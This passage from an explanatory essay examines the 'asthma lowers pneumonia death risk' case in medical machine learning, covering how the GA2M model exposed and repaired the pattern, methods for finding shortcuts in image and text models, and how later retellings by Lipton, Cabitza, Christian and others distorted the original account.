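Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts that probability to log odds. The baseline β₀ is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one feature adds to or subtracts from the risk score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

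The training program first fits the single-feature curves, using many small decision trees so that a curve can take almost any shape. It then ranks all 1,035 pairs of the 46 features by how well they explain the remaining errors. For the pneumonia data it kept the best ten pairs, which gave a model with 56 terms. The researchers repeated the fitting 100 times on resampled data to see how stable each curve was. They also shifted every term to average zero across the training patients, so deleting a term does not bias the predictions as a whole.

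On the 1997 study's test patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to read, had AUCs of 0.846 and 0.849. Most of the gain over logistic regression seems to have come from the GA2M's flexible curves. Logistic regression used ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ten age bands, and when the GA2M used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The comparison does not include a neural network, but the old networks' lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put them at roughly 0.86, so choosing a readable model reduced accuracy little, if at all, on these data.

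The asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. The paper shows it only in a small graph, whose axis stops at −0.4. This suggests that asthma lowered the predicted odds of death by at most about a third compared with the average patient, after accounting for the other features.

Caruana and colleagues described two repairs. An expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Suppose a patient's baseline and other terms add up to −3.7 and the asthma term is −0.3. The total of −4.0 corresponds to a 1.8% predicted risk of death. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the predicted risk to 2.4%, and redrawing it as +0.3 raises it to 3.2%. Neither repair requires retraining, and the rest of the model stays the same.

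The 1990s project had missed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, which the researchers found only when they read the GA2M. They proposed removing or editing these terms too if further investigation confirmed that better care explained the patterns. The heart-rate curve also showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the records coded every rate in that range as zero.

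### What an expert can miss

The method depends on someone finding a pattern odd. Asthma stood out because doctors know it is dangerous for people with pneumonia. A pattern caused by treatment decisions would attract less attention if it matched medical expectations. For instance, cancer greatly raised the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues gave sensible medical reasons for this. If doctors had also treated cancer patients less aggressively, that would have caused part of the increase, but the increase would look just as reasonable.

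An odd pattern can be hard to interpret. For example, the risk curve for age jumps at about 86. The researchers suggested that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but said the jump could also be an artefact of the model.

A model's size can also make such a rule hard to find. An expert can look through 56 terms, but the same paper's hospital readmission model has more than 4,000. The researchers suggested sorting the terms by importance, for example by how much the AUC drops without each one. A term that affects only a small group, as asthma probably does, could rank low on that list. Sorting the terms separately for each patient would help, because a strongly negative asthma term would then stand out for any patient with asthma.

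Removing a suspicious feature before training can make the problem harder to see. Geirhos and colleagues described an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not fix this, because the model could infer gender from details such as the names of women's colleges. Similarly, a pneumonia model trained without the asthma variable could pick up part of the pattern from variables such as wheezing. Caruana therefore advised leaving such features in, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and editing it afterwards.

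This makes the pattern more likely to show up in the asthma term, but does not guarantee it. Caruana noted in his 2017 slides that the same GA2M can be written in many ways, because part of a feature's effect can move between its own curve and its pair terms without changing any prediction. The training method is designed to put as much of the effect as possible into the single-feature curves. Related features can still share an effect, so setting the asthma term to zero might leave some of the pattern elsewhere in the model.

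The expert also has to choose the new value, which the inpatient records cannot supply. A redrawn curve therefore reflects medical judgement, even though it looks just like the curves learned from data.

### Finding shortcuts in images and text

A GA2M is readable because its inputs have names, such as "asthma" and "age". The inputs to an image model are pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel. Researchers usually have to train image and text models first and inspect or test them afterwards.

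*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses probes to look for shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model that learns from medical images and text together. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to see whether it contains certain information, such as whether an X-ray shows a chest drain. Finding the information does not prove that the model uses it for a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) addresses this by comparing models that encode a patient's age more or less strongly. If the models that encode age more strongly are also less fair, it counts that as a sign of a shortcut.

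With language models, researchers can change the test instead. Geirhos and colleagues described how BERT, an early language model, relied on clue words such as "not" to pick out the correct line of argument in a text. Its performance dropped to chance when researchers removed such clues from the data. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, reviewed evidence that much larger models also use simple, unreliable rules when they learn a task from examples in a prompt.

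Researchers can sometimes predict a shortcut from how the data was produced. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* examines models that predict the time until an event such as death. Medical records stop at a fixed date, so researchers can follow recent patients for less time than earlier ones. A model that can infer the date of a scan or note can therefore also infer the length of follow-up, which doesn't reflect the patient's health.

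These methods also depend on what people think to look for. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) notes that looking for regularities in a model's outputs depends on the auditor's ability to recognise them. Probing for a chest drain requires someone to suspect that drains matter. The Pittsburgh team had an advantage because its rule learner printed the asthma rule without anyone having to ask about asthma.

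## How the story spread and how faithfully it is told

Nearly every later version of the asthma case draws on the 2015 paper, which is also the source of some of the later mistakes. Caruana and colleagues explained in the paper that the team knew how to fix the asthma problem but dropped the neural networks for fear of other patterns that nobody had found. In the abstract, however, they wrote that surprising patterns had "prevented complex learned models from being fielded". Someone who read only the abstract would think the team dropped the networks because of the asthma rule itself. Caruana used almost the same sentence as the abstract's to announce later talks, including *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* at a 2016 workshop and *Intelligible Machine Learning Models for HealthCare* at the University of Cambridge.

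The 2015 paper is also ambiguous about whether doctors used logistic regression on patients. Its introduction calls the networks "too risky for use on real patients" and says the team used logistic regression instead. The project's papers report only tests on past records. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) stated that the researchers "chose to deploy" logistic regression to avoid the asthma risk. But by Caruana's account, the logistic regression had learned the same pattern and was just easier to correct.

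### Interpretability research

The case first became a standard example in research on interpretability, the study of how people can understand what a model has learned. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used it to show that acting on a model's predictions can make those predictions wrong. Lipton's four-sentence version leaves out the rule learner, the neural networks and intensive care. It keeps the essential point that asthmatics did better because they received more aggressive treatment, which using the model for triage would take away.

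Lipton also questioned a lesson people often draw from the case, that rules and linear models are safe because people can read them. A long list of rules can be harder to understand than a small neural network. The Pittsburgh rule learner generated 738 rules in the 1997 study, so a rule about asthma could easily have gone unread. Lipton added that a weight in a linear model can change sign when the model includes other features. For example, vaccination might seem to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

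*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 review of medical applications, proposed adding a feature to the pneumonia model that records whether each patient went to intensive care. The model could then show the chain "asthma → ICU → lower risk". This would help researchers test the usual explanation, but the model could not be used for admission decisions, because nobody knows whether a patient will go to intensive care until after the decision. Setting the feature to "no" for everyone would not solve the problem, because the asthmatics who stayed out of intensive care were probably less ill, and their death rate would understate the danger to the rest.

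*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) quotes the 2015 account at length and attributes the problem to the training outcomes, which did not represent medical risk. It also notes a drawback of dropping the network, since the data still contained information a human analyst could have used to improve treatment.

*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) changes the story more. It leaves out the 1990s and says researchers discovered the asthma pattern by reading the GA2M, the readable model from the 2015 paper. This overstates what the asthma example shows about the GA2M's ability to reveal unknown problems, because the researchers already knew about asthma. Caruana said in a Microsoft Research podcast (2018) that asthma was the first thing he checked. The GA2M did reveal similar, previously unknown patterns for other conditions. The 2019 review also says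 that all the asthmatics received aggressive care, while the 2015 paper says they "usually" did.

### The medical version and its critics

The case reached many doctors through *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, a two-page opinion article by Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini (2017) in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They gave death rates that are missing from the project's papers: 5.4% for pneumonia patients with asthma and 11.3% for those without. They thank Caruana for sharing unpublished results, which are probably the source of these rates.

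These figures make it possible to estimate how many patients had asthma. Overall, 10.86% of the 14,199 inpatients died. If s is the share with asthma, then

5.4s + 11.3(1 − s) = 10.86

and s is about 0.075. That makes roughly 1,060 patients with asthma, of whom about 57 died. At the other patients' death rate, about 120 would have died, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

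Cabitza and colleagues attributed the whole difference to intensive care, which is more than the data support. The gap between 5.4% and 11.3% is about −0.80 in log odds. The GA2M also accounts for age, other illnesses and test results, and its asthma term lowers the log odds by at most about half that amount. Much of the raw gap therefore probably reflects other differences between the two groups.

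The article also reads as if doctors had been using the system, although the 14,199 patients had left hospital or died years before the researchers trained their models on the records. It describes "the use of mortality risk prediction to make decisions" about where to treat these patients, and says that the software "suggested" treating asthmatics as lower-risk. Cabitza and colleagues also called intensive care a confounder, although in their own account it is a step between asthma and survival.

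The article had more than 50,000 views within a few days, according to Raamana (2017) in *Are physicians worried about computers machine learning their jobs?* Raamana thought the article blamed machine learning for other people's mistakes, and argued that an algorithm is not at fault for repeating what its training data showed. Proper validation, in Raamana's view, should include known medical facts, such as that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. Raamana also rejected the claim that the model could not have included the missing context, saying that anything people can write down can go into a model. McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017), in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?*, similarly argued that the concerns were reasonable but not specific to machine learning.

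Raamana was right that the learning algorithm worked correctly, but the proposed remedies are weaker than they sound. Researchers could have recorded who went to intensive care, but they had no way to record what would have happened to the same patients at home. Checking a model against medical knowledge works only for patterns that someone can see and thinks to check.

### How Caruana's own account changed

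Caruana has become less certain that the neural networks learned the asthma rule. In 2015, he and his co-authors wrote that the networks had "certainly" learned it. In a February 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, he was "pretty sure". He wrote "probably did, too" in his slides that August, and on the 2018 podcast he said "I assume". None of these versions mentions a new test of the networks. The later wording describes the evidence better, because the claim was always an inference from the rule learner.

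The explanation for the pattern changed too. The 2015 paper states as fact that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care. The February 2017 version presents this as a suggestion from the project's doctors, made when the researchers showed them the rule at a meeting. The doctors said the pattern was probably real and that asthmatics were probably admitted at once, "or possibly even to the ICU". Caruana added that asthmatics may pay more attention to their breathing and get help sooner. By the podcast, early care had become the main explanation. Caruana said asthmatics notice symptoms early, already have a doctor and receive aggressive treatment, and he did not mention intensive care.

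Most retellings state as fact that intensive care saved the asthmatics, though the doctors said only that it "probably" did. This is the more alarming explanation, because the rule would have been less dangerous if early treatment had saved them.

Caruana's other examples changed as well. The 2015 paper named chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as conditions that also seemed to lower risk. From 2017 on, he cited heart disease instead of lung disease. On the podcast, he said the model rated heart disease as even more protective than asthma, because people who have had a heart attack rush to hospital when their chest feels wrong and go to the front of the queue. According to the August 2017 slides, the model also rated patients aged 105 as safer than those aged 95.

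The 2015 paper does not name anyone who decided to drop the networks. On the podcast, Caruana said he had advised against using the network on patients, for the same reason the paper gives. He thought he could probably fix the asthma problem, but he was frightened of what else the network might have learned that was "similarly risky".

Caruana's later versions of the story put more weight on the model's purpose, and in both 2017 and 2022 he contrasted insurers with hospitals. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, he made a much broader claim, that every machine-learning model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. He gave examples but no count to support this. The journal's introduction attributes the asthma pattern to "other similar models", although the pattern came from the project for which Caruana had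 trained his network.

### Christian's account

The version best known to readers interested in AI safety is in Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about making AI systems do what people want. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, he said he had suspected early on that long-term AI safety and research on fairness, accountability and transparency were part of the same project, though about half of the people he spoke to disagreed. His view explains why the book covers a pneumonia model from the 1990s as well as the risks of much more powerful AI.

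The story opens the chapter on transparency. Richard Ambrosino, the first author of the 1995 paper on the rule learner, is training a rule-based model one night when he notices a strange rule that classifies patients with a history of asthma as low-risk and recommends treating them as outpatients. He asks Caruana what it could mean, and they take it to the next project meeting. The doctors say it is probably a real pattern. They consider asthma so serious in a pneumonia patient that they admit asthmatics immediately and "probably" put them in intensive care. Caruana sees that using the model would deny asthmatics the care that made them low-risk, and that his neural network must have learned the same thing.

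The scene comes from Christian's interviews with Caruana. The 2015 paper does not mention a late-night discovery, a conversation between the two researchers or a meeting with doctors, and it cites Ambrosino's work without saying that he found the rule. Caruana had told most of the story in public before Christian told it. He described the late-night discovery and the meeting in the February 2017 talk, and on the podcast he mentioned a friend at another university who had asked him about the rule. Christian added the friend's name and more of the dialogue. All these versions depend on Caruana's memory, so their agreement does not independently confirm the details.

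Christian then skips ahead twenty years, when Caruana trains a readable model on the old data. Caruana is shocked to find that it counts chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 as good for patients, and he says, "Thank God we didn't ship the neural net." The lesson is that a model can predict better than all its competitors and still contain dangerous patterns that nobody can see, so people need either models they can read or ways to look inside the ones they can't. The rest of the chapter covers both approaches.

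Christian's account is faithful to the 2015 paper on the main points. In both, the rule comes from the rule learner, the danger is a higher risk of death, and nobody uses the network on patients. Christian also keeps the doctors' uncertainty, which the paper had removed. But he writes more confidently in the narration around the quotations. The doctors say that asthmatics "probably" went to intensive care, and a few lines later Christian writes that their better survival was "precisely because of" the extra care. He gives the same explanation for the later discoveries, though Caruana and colleagues had only suspected that it applied to lung disease and chest pain.

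A more important difference is that the rule in Christian's book recommends outpatient treatment, while the rule in the 2015 paper only predicts that asthma lowers risk. The rules that Ambrosino and his colleagues printed in 1995 only sorted patients into risk groups, and the plan was to base admission decisions on those groups. Putting the recommendation into the rule makes the danger easier to see, but it hides the step from predicting to deciding, where the harm would have come from.

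### Summaries, reviews and teaching

Shorter accounts of the book introduced bigger errors. A 2020 summary for AI safety researchers lists the case as "The neural net that thought asthma reduced the risk of pneumonia". This label names the neural net instead of the rule learner, and refers to the risk of catching pneumonia instead of the risk of dying from it. Every patient in the data already had pneumonia, so no model could have learned from them who was likely to catch it. The post later quotes Christian's account at length and calls it one of the best examples of the benefits of transparency. Only the one-line label is wrong, so anyone who reads the whole post gets the correct story. One commenter raised the central problem by asking how a machine can learn when people have already tried to change the outcome.

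Alexander Chestnut's 2024 review, published by Hofstra University, also says that Caruana's neural network showed the asthma pattern, but it does explain that the model would have been disastrous as a guide to treatment despite its accurate predictions. Shortform's *PDF Summary*, a study guide, is less accurate. It credits the neural network to Christian and explains the danger by saying that people with asthma are more likely to contract pneumonia.

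In a 2021 university course, students presented the original paper by Caruana and colleagues as a lesson on the trade-off between accuracy and readability. The paper starts from that trade-off, but its results count against it. The readable GA2M was the most accurate model on the pneumonia data and almost tied for first on the hospital readmission data.

The table compares the main versions. A dash means that the version does not cover the point.

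| Version | Model that showed the rule | Whether the network learned it | Risk | Use on patients | Why the team dropped the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues, 2015 | Rule learner | Inferred, "certainly" | Dying | Network no, logistic regression unclear | Possible hidden patterns |
| Lipton, 2016 | Unnamed | – | Dying | No | – |
| Cabitza and colleagues, 2017 | Unnamed, with readable rules | – | Dying | Implied | – |
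| *Interpretable machine learning*, 2019 | GA2M | – | Dying | No | – |
| Christian, 2020 | Rule learner | Inferred, "must have" | Dying | No | Possible hidden patterns |
| One-line summary, 2020 | Neural network | Stated as fact | Catching pneumonia | – | – |
| Chestnut, 2024 | Neural network | Stated as fact | Bad outcomes | No | Partly Caruana's protests |
| *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, 2025 | Unnamed | – | Dying | Logistic regression, yes | Asthma pattern |

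Saying that the researchers found the rule in the neural network distorts the story most. If they could have seen the pattern there, they could also have looked for other dangerous patterns, and they would have had much less reason to reject the network. This version makes the case about a model's strange mistake, but the team was worried because it could not tell what mistakes the network contained.

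Retellings that give the asthma rule as the reason the team dropped the network similarly suggest that fixing the rule would have made the network safe, a conclusion the team rejected. Retellings that imply doctors used a model on patients make a different kind of error, because they present a danger that researchers noticed in advance as evidence of what happens when hospitals adopt such systems.

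Lipton's version leaves out the rule learner, which is harmless because his point is about how treatment decisions can invalidate a model. The omission would matter in an argument for readable models, because the team found the problem through the rule learner.
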